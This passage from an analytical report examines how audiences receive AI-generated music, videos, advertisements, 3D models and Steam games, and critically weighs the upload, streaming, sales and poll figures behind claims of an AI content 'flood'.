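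Other people want something easy to watch. Ludmila Lupinacci, a lecturer in digital media at the University of Leeds, told the news agency AFP that the fruit series met a demand for media that helps people switch off or laugh for a few minutes, perhaps more so when the rest of the feed is distressing. *AI-generated pet videos win over young Chinese viewers* (Li, 2026) similarly describes the cats' adventures as an escape in which viewers recognise their own routines. This is roughly the unmet demand Kommers and colleagues had in mind, although human-made sitcoms have long offered the same comfort.

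Some people watch ironically or guiltily. Reddit users described laughing at videos they also found disturbing, and AFP found people who hate-watched the fruit series. At least some of these viewers still count as people who enjoy the videos, since anyone who claims to watch something ironically every night is presumably getting some pleasure from it.

People also enjoy generating things themselves, even when the result isn't good. Hadley Wickham, a statistician who writes widely used software for the programming language R, asked an AI agent for a whimsical video about genzplyr, a joke package full of Gen Z slang. He told the agent to come up with everything, including the script, music and voice, and to spend no more than $10. The request took him about five minutes. Wickham (2026), in *What is slop?*, writes that he loves the video and that it is "100% slop", because none of the thinking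 in it was his. He also generates songs for his colleagues, including a complaint about the company's expenses software.

Wickham's two rules for sharing slop are that nobody should need to deal with it to get their work done and that everyone should know in advance that it is slop. He doesn't consider a later video slop. He spent an hour or two on it, approving the outline, choosing a Bauhaus design and recording his own voice. His test is how much of himself he put in, so a viewer who saw only the two videos might not be able to apply it.

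The MEOMURU song fits none of these descriptions. Its listeners seem to like it because they recognize their own lives in the lyrics, which is also why people have always liked sad ballads.

### Advertisements that people rejected

Large companies using the same tools have had a much worse reception. In November 2024 Coca-Cola released three AI-generated Christmas films modelled on its 1995 advertisement with red lorries in the snow. Commenters called them soulless, and the animator Alex Hirsch joked that the company's red came from the blood of out-of-work artists. Coca-Cola defended the films as a combination of human creativity and technology. In 2025 it made another, mostly with animals in place of people, which drew much the same complaints. The company said about 100 people had worked on the new film, roughly as many as on a conventional production, and that AI specialists had generated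 and refined more than 70,000 clips.

McDonald's in the Netherlands withdrew its December 2025 film, *It's the Most Terrible Time of the Year*, after criticism, having first turned off comments on YouTube. The film showed a series of Christmas disasters and suggested hiding in a McDonald's until January. The production company said that its team had hardly slept for seven weeks while making it. Many people objected to the film's cynicism about Christmas as well as to the AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the backlash was about the AI. In February 2026 the vodka brand Svedka showed dancing robots in what it called the first primarily AI-generated national advertisement at the Super Bowl. Its owner said that rebuilding the main robot and training the AI to move it had taken about four months. Viewers again complained online that the brand should have hired people.

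People who comment on an advertisement may not represent everyone who sees it. The research company System1 tests advertisements by asking a panel of ordinary viewers what they feel, and it gave Coca-Cola's 2024 film 5.9 stars, the highest score on its scale. The panel probably liked the familiar song and lorries, and some members may not have noticed the AI. The score shows that most people can enjoy a film that others are denouncing, but not that they approve of AI in advertising. A company that looks only at sales and test scores has little reason to stop using AI in its advertisements.

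### Accepted and resented uses

Effort doesn't explain why people enjoyed the hits but not the advertisements. Viewers gave Coca-Cola no credit for its 70,000 clips, or the Dutch team for its seven sleepless weeks, while Wickham's colleagues presumably don't mind that his songs take minutes to make. Quality doesn't explain it well either, since the lip movements in "Fruit Love Island" were worse than those in any Super Bowl advertisement.

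Who uses the software, and for what, seems to matter more. When someone sent relatives a Ghibli-style portrait of the family dog, no illustrator lost a commission, because nobody would have paid for one. When the White House posted a Ghibli-style picture of an immigration officer arresting a weeping woman, many people were disgusted, though mainly by the mockery. Coca-Cola had paid film crews for decades and could afford to do so again. Viewers can also scroll past a cat video, but they have less choice about an advertisement in the middle of a football game.

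Honesty also affects how people respond, as "Rubberz" shows. Stereogum's writer accepts that AI is now built into many studio tools, and objects much more to generating a whole song and lying about it. But being open about using AI, as Coca-Cola was, doesn't guarantee that people will welcome the work. The creator of "Fruit Love Island" quit because of the hate they received, even though the work was plainly AI-generated and they reported earning nothing from it.

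These explanations come from a few famous cases that differ in many ways. Researchers could test them by showing people the same generated film, telling some that a student made it as a joke and others that a soft drink company made it to save money, and asking both groups whether they would watch another.

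## How much AI content is uploaded, seen and bought

For every AI-generated hit, there are thousands of AI-generated songs, videos and games that hardly anyone plays. In June 2026 about half of the new tracks uploaded to Deezer were AI-generated, but AI tracks got no more than 3% of the listening. Both figures are probably about right, because one measures uploads and the other measures listening. Producers can upload in bulk for almost nothing. Recommendations largely determine how many of those uploads reach people, who then choose or pay for only some of them. Articles about a "flood" of AI content often give a figure for one of these measures and imply another.

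### Music on Deezer

Deezer has run a detection tool on new tracks since January 2025. It looks for usually inaudible traces that song generators leave in the audio. At the start it flagged about 10% of daily uploads, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). The later figures in the table come from ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms* for both Aprils, LexisNexis for late 2025, Music Business Worldwide's *Deezer* for January 2026 and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) for June. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

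| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of new uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | about 91,000 |
| Late 2025 | 50,000 | about a third | about 100,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | about 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | about 90,000 |

The number of non-AI tracks uploaded has barely changed, so AI songs have so far added to human music rather than replaced it, at least in the number of uploads. The Next Web reports that AI tracks made up more than half of all June uploads, but Deezer claims this in its notes only for peak days, so the share for the whole month may have been slightly lower.

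Deezer says its tool misses about two in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human ones. At June's volumes, it would miss about 180 AI tracks a day and wrongly flag fewer than nine human ones. Deezer sells the tool to other companies and measured these rates itself, and a new generator might evade it for a while. Even so, the errors would have to be many times larger to change the trend. The meaning of "fully AI-generated" is less clear. The tool examines only the audio, so it might well flag a song like MEOMURU's ballad, whose lyrics people wrote.

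### Uploads compared with listening

AI tracks account for between 1% and 3% of streams on Deezer. Comparing this with the 50% AI share of uploads doesn't show how much listeners avoid AI music, because the uploads are all new, while people listen to a catalogue that goes back decades. If every song uploaded next week were AI-generated, most subscribers would still play the albums they already liked.

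The AI share of the whole catalogue is a better comparison. Deezer detected 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025 and has about 120 million songs, according to Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*. That is about 11% of the catalogue, not the roughly 1% that Paste gives. AI tracks therefore get perhaps a tenth to a quarter of the streams expected from their share of the catalogue. The shortfall is probably larger now, since producers uploaded roughly as many AI tracks in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025.

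This doesn't measure what listeners prefer, because Deezer keeps flagged tracks out of its recommendations, which it says drastically limits their reach. Most new songs by unknown people also get very few plays, whether or not they are made with AI. For a fair test, Deezer would have to equally recommend AI and human tracks that unknown artists released in the same week and count the plays, but it has published no such test.

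Many streams of AI tracks don't come from listeners. Deezer judged up to 85% of them fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% of all streams. If AI tracks get 2 of every 100 streams and 85% of those are fraudulent, they account for 0.3 of the 92 genuine streams, or about 0.3%. That share is roughly 0.2% if AI tracks get 1% of all streams, and 0.5% if they get 3%. The true share could be higher because 85% is an upper limit.

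The figure is for streams, not tracks, so it doesn't show that people upload these tracks mainly to commit fraud, as Deezer concludes, or that most of the music is fraud, as The Next Web's headline says. A few people with many automated accounts could produce most of the plays, while many more hobbyists upload songs that nobody hears. Deezer now plans to delete AI tracks that have gone six months without a play, which suggests that there are many such tracks.

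### Videos on YouTube

For Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*, researchers at the video-editing software company opened a new YouTube account in 2025 and watched the first 500 Shorts that YouTube recommended. They judged 104 of them (21%) to be AI-generated, though none of the first 16. They also counted 165 (33%) as "brainrot", which they define as nonsensical, compulsively watchable videos that are often but not always made with AI. Kapwing's summary says that 21% to 33% of the feed may be "AI slop or brainrot", but only the 21% is an estimate of the AI share.

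If the 500 videos had been independent, chance would move the 21% figure by less than four percentage points either way in most repeats. But they were hardly independent, because YouTube chooses each video partly from how the viewer reacted to earlier ones, and Kapwing tried only one account. Most viewers also have years of history that a new account lacks, so the 21% is poor evidence of the average feed, though it is decent evidence of what YouTube showed new users that autumn.

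Kapwing's researchers also went through the 100 top trending channels in each country and identified the AI slop channels by hand. Spain had only eight, but their 20.2 million subscribers were the most of any country. South Korea's 11 had 8.45 billion views. According to Villpress, the worldwide total was 278 channels out of 15,000, with 63 billion views and about $117 million a year in estimated revenue. That is just under 2% of the leading channels, compared with 21% of Shorts on the new account. The figures are consistent because the first covers successful channels of every kind, many with long videos and established audiences, while the second covers recommendations in a feed of short clips.

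Kapwing's revenue estimates are its weakest figures. Each is the midpoint of a range from Social Blade, which estimates earnings from view counts. The top channel, Bandar Apna Dost, which shows a realistic monkey in human situations, had 2.07 billion views and estimated earnings of $4.25 million a year, or about $2 per thousand views. Shorts usually earn far less, often only a few cents per thousand views, and Kapwing did not know whether the channel earned any advertising money. The channel's true earnings could easily be a tenth of the estimate or lower.

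Viewers sorting by eye miss good generated videos and mistake odd human ones for AI. Kapwing's researchers also had to judge which AI channels were careless enough to count as slop, and people who sort videos for a report about slop may be inclined to apply that label.

Young children seem to see more of this material. New York Times reporters reviewed more than 1,000 videos that YouTube recommends to young children, in an investigation reprinted as The Star's *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed* (2026). In one video, a horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg during "Old MacDonald Had a Farm". The reporters watched a video from a popular children's channel, then scrolled through the recommended Shorts for 15 minutes at a time. In one session, after a CoComelon video of "Wheels on the Bus", more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated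 visuals.

The 40% comes from that single session, which can't have held more than a few dozen clips, but people have repeated it as if it described all 1,000 videos. The reporters may also have chosen to publish that session because it was striking. They identified AI videos more carefully than Kapwing did, checking for YouTube's labels and visible errors and then using a detection tool. The Star adds that YouTube doesn't require labels on animated AI videos for children, so counting only labelled videos would miss most of them.

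These counts measure exposure and are weak evidence of choice, since a two-year-old who watches whatever comes next has not chosen it. Syeda Jaria Hassan, who makes AI singalongs full-time in Pakistan, told the reporters that children's television relies just as heavily on visual effects. That may be true, but a parent can choose a television programme in advance, whereas one mother the reporters interviewed found disturbing Shorts only afterwards, in her two-year-old's viewing history.

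### AI-written web pages

The best-known estimate for text comes from *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), by the search marketing firm Graphite. Graphite took 65,000 English-language articles published since 2020 from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and ran them through Surfer's AI detector. The firm counted an article as AI-generated if the detector attributed more than half of it to AI. By this measure, AI-generated articles overtook human-written ones in November 2024, and their share then stayed close to half. In Google's search results, however, Graphite classed only about 14% of articles as AI-generated.

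Everything here depends on the tool. Graphite tried it on articles published before ChatGPT existed, and it wrongly flagged about 4.2% of them. It missed only about 0.6% of articles that the researchers had generated themselves. Anyone can correct for errors like these:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

This lowers the 50% only to about 48%, but it lowers the 14% for search results to about 10%. As with accusations against artists, false alarms matter more when most of the work is human. The true miss rate may be higher, since the researchers tested only plain output from one model, and writers can hide AI text from a detection tool by editing it or fine-tuning the model. Many newspapers also block Common Crawl, so the archive probably contains too little human journalism.

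The cut-off for counting a page as AI-written affects the results even more than the errors do. In 2025 the search software company Ahrefs examined 900,000 new web pages and found some AI text on 74% of them, but its tool classified only 2.5% as wholly AI-written. A writer could therefore cite the same study to claim either that AI had taken over the web or that it had hardly arrived. All these figures date from 2025, and the shares may well have risen since.

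The search results suggest that much AI text attracts few readers, possibly because search engines demote it, because it is low quality, or because it sits on new websites with no reputation. But people also reach pages in other ways, and Graphite did not count visits.

### Sales of 3D models

CGTrader is an online shop where architects, game designers and film-makers buy 3D models of objects such as cars and sofas. It began accepting AI-generated models about a year before it published *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026), which covers June 2025 to May 2026. AI-generated models made up 17.6% of uploads and 1.1% of revenue, according to Fabbaloo's *CGTrader Report Reveals 3D Model Marketplace Trends, AI Performance*, and 2.6% of sales, according to Rogelberg's *'Buyers aren't yet opening their wallets'* (2026).

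CGTrader's figures also compare AI's share of new uploads with its share of sales from the whole catalogue, so they don't show that buyers are refusing to pay for AI models, as the company says. CGTrader reports that supply grew by 18.5% in the year. If that means the number of models on sale, the year's uploads made up about 16% of the catalogue by the end of the year, and AI models only about 3%. AI models made up 2.6% of sales, so each would have been about as likely to sell as any other model. They may have done slightly better, since the average AI model had been on sale for only part of the year.

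Buyers paid less for AI-generated models, which made up 2.6% of sales but 1.1% of revenue. Their average price was therefore about 42% of that of other models. Sellers may charge less for models that cost them little to make, the models may be simpler, or buyers may be unwilling to pay more.

CGTrader's head, Dalia Lasaite, told Rogelberg that customers don't hate AI and just want better quality. The company's survey partly supports this, but most buyers were not judging from experience. 404 Media's *AI Generated 3D Models Flood Market* reports that 20% of buyers had found an AI model not good enough, 7% had used one after heavy editing and 5% said it had worked well. The other two-thirds or so reported no such experience. *StAI Away* (Mensley, 2026) reports that 72% of people buying models for 3D printing, where a bad file may fail to print, had not used an AI model at all.

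404 Media also reports that CGTrader ranks models by signs of quality, including past sales. This puts new models at a disadvantage, and nearly all AI models on CGTrader are new. The result may not apply to other markets either. Rogelberg mentions a 2025 Stanford University study of an online art marketplace, where people gravitated towards AI-generated pictures. Someone who wants a pleasant picture has less reason to worry about faults than someone who needs a 3D model to animate.

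### Games on Steam

Steam, the largest store for PC games, has asked developers since January 2024 to disclose AI-generated content on their games' pages. GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it* gives the yearly totals from SteamDB, an independent site that tracks Steam.

| Year | New games | With AI disclosure | Share | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18,409 | 2,215 | 12% | 16,194 |
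| 2025 | 21,170 | 4,677 | 22% | 16,493 |
| 2026, to December 1 | 29,554 | 12,311 | 42% | 17,243 |

Most of the growth is in games with AI disclosures, much as AI tracks account for most of the growth on Deezer. In November 2026, 2,790 of 5,253 new games (53%) had AI disclosures, according to Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026). More games came out that month than in all of 2016. But players can still buy older games, and only 13.3% of the 141,649 games checked for GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures* have them.

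Steam disclosures come from developers rather than a detection tool, so their errors are different. A developer may not disclose AI use, and an honest one must disclose a single generated texture in the same way as a game made almost entirely by AI. The rules have also changed, and according to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*, the form now covers content that players see or hear, but not tools used behind the scenes.

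Developers also add AI disclosures to games after release, so counts for earlier years keep rising. The pseudonymous analyst fragwyz checked 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026 for *Three years of AI on Steam*. Among AI games with significant revenue, 22% had gained the disclosure after release, many around the time of the rule change in January 2026.

Steam doesn't publish sales, so analysts estimate them from the number of reviews. fragwyz assumes 30 sales per review and puts the AI share at roughly 10% to 27% of sales from late 2025 onwards, compared with about a third of launches by mid-2026. The sales share fluctuates because it can depend on a couple of hits. Games with an AI disclosure reached 100 reviews about 55% as often as games without one, and this hadn't improved in two years.

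Few of the Steam games that openly use generative AI earn much money. Together they earned an estimated $660 million in 2025, according to GamesRadar+'s *Steam games that openly use generative AI earned $660 million this year*, but that total includes *Call of Duty: Black Ops 6* and *Stellaris*, which large teams made with some help from AI. Only 702 of the 10,258 games had earned more than $10,000, according to WN Hub's *Games featuring AI-generated content earned $660 million on Steam, according to analytics*. Most games without AI also fail, and fragwyz estimates that the top 1% of all games earn about 94% of the revenue.

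### Whether the disclosure reduces sales

*AI in Games* (Burton, 2025), a study for the analytics company Game Oracle, is the most careful attempt to isolate the effect of AI. Burton counted the first-month reviews of 9,879 paid games released between January and October 2025. Games with an AI disclosure averaged four reviews and the others averaged seven, according to Notebookcheck's *Study suggests AI is hurting video game sales*. After controlling for publisher, the developer's experience and the type of game, Burton found that games with a disclosure had about 53% fewer reviews.

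Players may well avoid games when they see the AI disclosure. Bazzaz and Cooper (2026), in *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games*, found that reviewers who discussed AI tended to take its use as a sign that the developer had invested little in the game. Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026), in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, found that negative reviews of games with disclosures also contain more criticism of AI. But Bazzaz and Cooper deliberately selected reviews that mentioned AI and took 70% of them from people who did not recommend the game, so their study is good evidence of why some players object but can't show how many do.

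Games with AI disclosures also differ from other games in ways unrelated to the disclosure. In Bazzaz and Cooper's data, 28.7% of games with disclosures were casual games, compared with 12.7% on Steam as a whole, and the paid games with disclosures were about a dollar cheaper. Burton controlled for the type of game but had no measure of budget, marketing or polish, and a developer with no money for an artist probably has none for advertising either.

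A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that games made on a tiny budget get ten reviews on average and others get 40, and that players don't care whether a game uses AI. If 80% of the AI games and 30% of the rest have tiny budgets, the AI games would average 16 reviews and the rest 31. The difference in budgets alone would give AI games 48% fewer reviews, which is almost the whole gap.

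PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam* quotes Game Oracle's answer to this objection, which is that a hidden factor could explain the result only if it nearly tripled the odds of using AI and also cut reviews by 22%. This can't be right as quoted, because such a factor would produce a gap of only 22% even if every AI game had it and no other game did. The factor would have to be much stronger, like the tiny budgets in the example, which cut a game's reviews by three-quarters. Budgets could plausibly matter that much in a market as unequal as Steam.

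PC Gamer also reports that AI made no difference to low-quality games and did the most harm to developers who otherwise had good prospects. This fits the idea that players penalize games for disclosing AI use, since they don't see the disclosure on games they never come across. It also fits the explanation that a game with almost no reviews has few to lose. Kano (2026), in *Steamでは「AI使用開示作品」の売上が低い傾向あり*, describes a later analysis that again found lower estimated sales for games that disclosed AI use. Kano also doubts that the disclosure caused this, because many of the games looked likely to fail from the start.

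*AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (Madanamootoo and Alla, 2026) found that games disclosing AI use had a median of 85.9% positive reviews in a subsample, which is typical for Steam. Madanamootoo and Alla have both founded AI companies, one of which makes planning software for game developers. More importantly, people who refuse to buy AI games don't review them, so good ratings don't rule out a large boycott.

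The late disclosures offer a better test, which nobody seems to have run. When a developer adds the notice to a game already on sale, buyers get new information about the same game. Researchers could compare its sales in the weeks before and after with those of similar games that added no notice. Until then, it is reasonable to believe that the notice reduces sales of some games, but the 53% figure is probably too high.

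### Supply or experience

"Flood" is a fair word for the supply of AI content among new songs and games, and probably among new web articles. How much of it people see or hear depends on the platform. Deezer's listeners hear very little because the company filters it out, and Google's users saw a modest amount in 2025. On YouTube, one in five videos shown to a new account was AI-generated, and a child's feed could apparently contain more. "Flood" also describes what at least some YouTube viewers see, though nobody has measured a representative sample of ordinary feeds.

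Uploads that reach no audience can still be a burden for whoever has to review them. Of the 11,127 games, demos and add-ons released on Steam in November 2026, with or without AI, 83% never had more than ten people playing at once, GamesRadar+ reports. Valve, which runs Steam, had to review them before release. At the end of that month, it cancelled its February 2027 festival of game demos, citing "significant delays" in reviewing after a jump in submissions. Valve did not mention AI, according to Output Lag, but the delays also affect developers who have never used it.

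## What people say about AI art in polls

In polls, large majorities say AI-generated work should carry a label, and most people think AI music threatens musicians' livelihoods. People are more divided over whether they would like a work less if they learned AI had made it. Opinion varies by country and age. Many of the most quoted figures come from companies with something to sell, such as AI tools or AI-detection software.

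### Paintings, songs and speeches

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults from June 9 to 15, 2025, for *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, published that September. Pew asked people to imagine seven situations in which AI did something a person usually does. In most of them, people imagined liking the result before they learned about the AI. Pew asked half of the people about a painting and the other half about a song. It recruits people from randomly chosen home addresses, so the sample should represent the country well.

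| What AI did | More negative | No change | More positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped write a candidate's speech | 71% | 25% | 3% |
| Decided on a loan | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| Wrote a news article | 56% | 36% | 7% |
| Made a painting | 49% | 48% | 3% |
| Recommended a medical treatment | 45% | 41% | 13% |
| Answered a customer's questions | 41% | 53% | 6% |
| Created a song | 38% | 58% | 3% |

Reactions leaned negative in all seven cases, but the article describes many Americans as expressing no opinion in either direction, which is a little misleading. For the song and the painting, Pew Research Center (2025) worded the middle answer as "Not change your views", and people who chose it were expressing the opinion that AI made no difference. Some of them may have been unsure, since the questions offered no "don't know".

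People objected to the painting more than to the song by 11 points, a gap too large to be chance. They may think of a painting as handmade but already assume that machines play a large part in recorded music. Listeners in the label experiments also didn't mind when electronic music was credited to AI.

These answers are predictions, and people can be wrong about how they would react. The experiments found that an AI label lowers average liking only slightly. That could mean only about half of viewers mark a picture down, as the poll suggests, or that nearly everyone marks it down a little, including people who say they wouldn't.

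Americans are also pessimistic about what AI will do to creativity in general. In the same survey, 53% thought it would make people worse at thinking creatively and 16% thought it would make them better. Opinion is more evenly split on AI's effects so far. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,128 American adults that August, 42% said AI had had a negative impact on creative culture, such as art, music and games, and 32% said a positive one.

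### Two surveys about AI music

Ipsos has run two surveys on AI music for Deezer, a year apart. Deezer published the second on November 17, 2026. It covers 9,000 people in the United States, Canada, Brazil, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, of whom 6,672 use music streaming services. The table compares it with the first, which Ipsos ran online in October 2025 with adults aged 18 to 65.

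| Opinion of fully AI-generated music, or of AI in music | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Should carry a clear label | 80% | 80% |
| Threatens musicians' livelihoods | 70% | 69% |
| Could reduce creativity in music production | 64% | 67% |
| Will bring more low-quality, generic music | 51% | 54% |
| Doesn't belong in the main charts | 52% | 60% |
| Would listen at least once out of curiosity (streaming users) | 66% | 61% |
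| Would skip it without listening (streaming users) | 40% | 43% |
| Would like to filter it out (streaming users) | 45% | 41% |

*Deezer-Studie* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) reports that 43% of respondents would skip AI songs. It also reports that a third of Germans want AI songs kept off the charts, 27% want separate AI charts, and only 6% want them treated like any other song.

Listening once out of curiosity is weak evidence of interest, because someone could easily try one AI song and skip all the others. Wanting a label is also easy, because it takes no effort from the listener, and people in surveys tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. The 80% figure is high enough that neither point changes the basic result, but it doesn't measure how many people would look at the label or act on it.

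People care how much of the work AI does. In 2026, 45% found it acceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master a track, while 54% found it unacceptable for them to create a full track with little human involvement. Scientific American's *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist* expresses much the same preference in its title, though whether someone who uses AI counts as an artist is a separate question.

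Deezer has a commercial interest in these answers. It sells a detection tool, and Terroy (2026) reports in *Deezer to launch AI music filter* that the company planned to let listeners remove AI songs from search results the following month. But Deezer also published figures that don't help its case, including a fall in the share of people who want such a filter.

### Differences between countries

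The most striking change was in the United States, where the share of respondents who called AI a valuable tool for helping musicians create music fell from 54% in 2025 to 37% a year later. The new figure is close to the 35% average for all eight countries, so Americans went from unusually optimistic to fairly typical. The share of Americans who expect a loss of creativity rose four points, to 69%. If about 1,000 Americans answered each year, as many as in Germany, chance could explain that rise but not the 17-point fall.

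Brazilians are much more positive, with 61% calling AI a valuable tool for making music. The French are the most in favor of labels, with 88% wanting them on fully AI-generated music and 90% on AI-assisted music, and 76% expect AI to reduce creativity. The two countries probably do differ, but these figures come from different questions, and a Brazilian can think AI is useful to musicians and still want to know when they have used it.

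Opinions of AI music don't reliably improve as more people hear it. In Brazil, 63% believe they have heard a fully AI-generated song, up from 46% in 2025, and people there are enthusiastic. In Germany, the share rose from 36% to 50%, Schwarzkopp reports, while the share who expect such music to become popular fell from 46% to 33%. People can only report what they noticed, so the 46% of Japanese respondents who say they have never heard an AI song may include many who have.

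Russians seem at least as wary as Western Europeans. Sostav's *59% опрошенных россиян выступают против использования ИИ в искусстве* (2026) describes a November poll in which 59% said creative professionals should not use AI in their work and 60% said its use lowers society's cultural level. About a third accepted AI in architecture (33%) and film (32%), compared with 25% in music, 18% in visual art, 11% in literature and 10% in theatre. This may be because people already associate architecture and film with computers and large teams, and a novel with one person.

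In the same poll, 93% wanted some kind of marking on AI work, but 63% would not pay more for work made entirely by people. The article gives no sample size or method. A music streaming service and a technology site sponsored the poll, so the respondents may have been mostly their users, who may differ from other Russians.

### AI tracks in people's playlists

In the survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. But nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 had at least one such track in their playlists. Deezer takes this as a sign that many listeners don't know what they have saved.

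The two figures describe different people. Ipsos surveyed a sample of the public in eight countries, while Deezer scanned the playlists of its new customers without asking them what they thought the playlists contained. People who bring their playlists to a new service probably have more music saved than most listeners.

Even if the two groups were exactly alike, the share of listeners who wrongly thought their playlists were free of AI could be anywhere from 31% to 57%. It would be 31% if the 26% who didn't think their playlists were free of AI were all among the 57% who had an AI track, and 57% if none of them were.

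A single track is also enough for a person to count. Suppose that everyone has 500 songs saved and that AI tracks are scattered among them at random. If one song in 600 is AI-generated, the share of people with at least one is:

1 − (1 − 1/600)^500 ≈ 57%

If people had 2,000 songs each, one AI track in about 2,400 would be enough to produce the 57%. So AI music could be a tiny part of what people save.

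False alarms matter more here than in Deezer's counts of uploads, because a single one can put a whole collection in the wrong group. Deezer gives an upper limit of one false alarm per 10,000 human tracks. At that rate, the tool would wrongly flag at least one track in about 5% of collections of 500 human songs and 18% of collections of 2,000.

Many people probably have an AI track in their playlists without knowing it, since most listeners can't recognise one and other services often don't label them. To find out how many, Deezer would have to ask new subscribers whether they think their playlists contain AI tracks before scanning the playlists.

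### Confidence in spotting AI

Pollsters often ask people whether they could recognise AI work without showing them any. In November 2026, for example, YouGov's *How confident are you that you can tell* asked Americans about AI-generated advertisements. The answers measure confidence rather than skill, and the results depend heavily on which answers count as confident.

The polling company Verasight asked 1,000 American adults in November 2025 how confident they were that they could recognise AI-generated videos. About 11% were completely confident, 34% fairly confident and 26% somewhat confident. A journalist could truthfully report that 11%, 45% or 71% of Americans are confident, depending on which answers are counted. The headline on Verasight's report uses "seven-in-ten".

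In a Pew Research Center survey, only 12% of respondents were extremely or very confident that they could tell whether pictures, video and text were made by AI or by people. Another 35% were somewhat confident, but 76% said that being able to tell was extremely or very important to them.

Confidence also depends on the medium. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April survey of 1,082 American adults, 35% thought they could always or usually tell an AI video from a real one, compared with 31% for photographs, 25% for text and 22% for music. More people said they could "rarely" or "never" tell for music (31%) and text (28%) than said they "always" or "usually" could. The low confidence about music seems justified, given how listeners did in the blind tests.

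Confidence in recognising AI in advertisements varies similarly. In Australia, 34% of people are confident they can recognise an AI advertisement, according to YouGov's *45% of Australians say AI-generated ads*. In Britain, 46% are confident they can recognise AI images in advertising, including 72% of those aged 18 to 24, according to The Harris Poll UK's *The Authenticity Trade-Off*.

Polls that seem to be about experience also depend on people's guesses about what is AI-made. Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising*, a 2026 survey run with Bentley University, found that 79% of Americans had seen advertisements in the past 30 days that looked AI-made. People probably made some of those advertisements, and respondents must also have missed some that were AI-made. Their opinions of businesses using AI in advertising are clearer, with 49% negative, 19% positive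 and 32% neutral.

Pangram's *67% of People Consuming Online Content Are Spotting Misleading Info from AI* (2026) is based on a YouGov poll of 2,557 people. The poll asked people what they think they can spot, but the title presents their answers as fact. Pangram makes a detection tool, and companies that sell such tools have a reason to blur the difference between confidence and skill.

### Wanting disclosure and practising it

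People also want AI use disclosed outside music. Angelo reports in *Consumers demand AI transparency from brands, global study finds* that 86% of 9,869 adults in seven countries want brands to disclose AI-generated content. YouGov surveyed them in February and March 2026 for Meltwater, which sells media monitoring. Singapore was the only Asian country in the study.

Support for disclosure drops when AI does less of the work. In YouGov's *What do the public think of AI-written articles*, a poll of 2,014 British adults in February 2026, 79% wanted journalists to disclose AI-generated pictures or graphics, compared with 71% for AI summaries, 60% for using AI to come up with ideas and 49% for proofreading. Musicians who worry that a song with a corrected note would get the same label as a generated song therefore have some public sympathy, although most listeners in Deezer's survey wanted labels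 on AI-assisted music too.

People seem less strict about disclosing AI use in their own work than in other people's. TechRadar's *Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI* reports on a survey of 7,200 adults in the United States, the European Union, Britain and Latin America. The "half" in the headline is the 46% who said they would not disclose AI's role in work under their own name. In the same survey, 54% said other people should disclose it.

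The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* calls this a contradiction and concludes that people overwhelmingly want disclosure, "just not by them". The figures don't establish that, because the 46% who would hide their use of AI could be exactly the people outside the 54% who want disclosure. Many people may well expect disclosure from others while hiding their own use, but to count them, the pollsters would have to report how many respondents gave both answers.

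The survey has other weaknesses. It covered work in general, from private emails to professional reports, not just art. Its sponsor, Use.AI, sells access to AI models and benefits if people see using them as normal. The company did not disclose how it found respondents. The survey also reported that 69% consider AI output their own if they wrote the instructions and approved the result, so they may see nothing to disclose.

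Far fewer people admit to having submitted AI-produced work as their own. In YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30*, 11% of Americans and 21% of those under 30 said they had. The 11% is a share of all respondents, including those who never use AI, and some may not have wanted to admit it. Creative workers probably conceal their AI use more often, since more than half of those in Envato's survey did not tell their clients about it.

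### Age and personal use

Younger Americans are much more likely than older ones to say they object to AI art. In Pew Research Center's survey, 66% of adults under 30 said they would like a painting less if they found out AI had made it, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. For a song, the figures were 53% and 26%. White Americans (54%) were also more likely than Asian (49%), Hispanic (40%) or Black Americans (34%) to say they would like the painting less.

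British polling on advertising shows the same pattern, but less strongly. YouGov's *Half of Britons have seen AI-generated actors in ads* reports that 83% of people aged 18 to 34 would trust a brand less if it used AI actors, compared with 74% of those over 55. YouGov polled 2,012 adults on July 6 and 7, 2026. In Australia, by contrast, younger people are generally more positive about AI advertisements and older people more sceptical.

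The American pattern is also the opposite of de Rooij's finding that the bias against AI-labelled art is stronger among older participants. Older people may say a label makes no difference but still rate the picture lower, while younger people may be protesting when they say they would like it less. The experiments also drew on participants from several countries, so both results could be right.

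Under-30s are also the most likely to have passed off AI work as their own, so their objections don't come from avoiding the technology altogether. They may resent AI partly because they expect it to hurt them. In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 American adults, described in The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, 81% of those born between 1997 and 2008 expected AI to reduce job opportunities, more than in any other age group.

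YouGov found that 28% of Americans who use AI several times a day had hidden their use from a partner or relative, compared with 18% of those who use it once a day and 9% of all adults. Frequent users have more AI use to hide, so the difference may not mean they are more ashamed of it.

### Whether opinion is hardening

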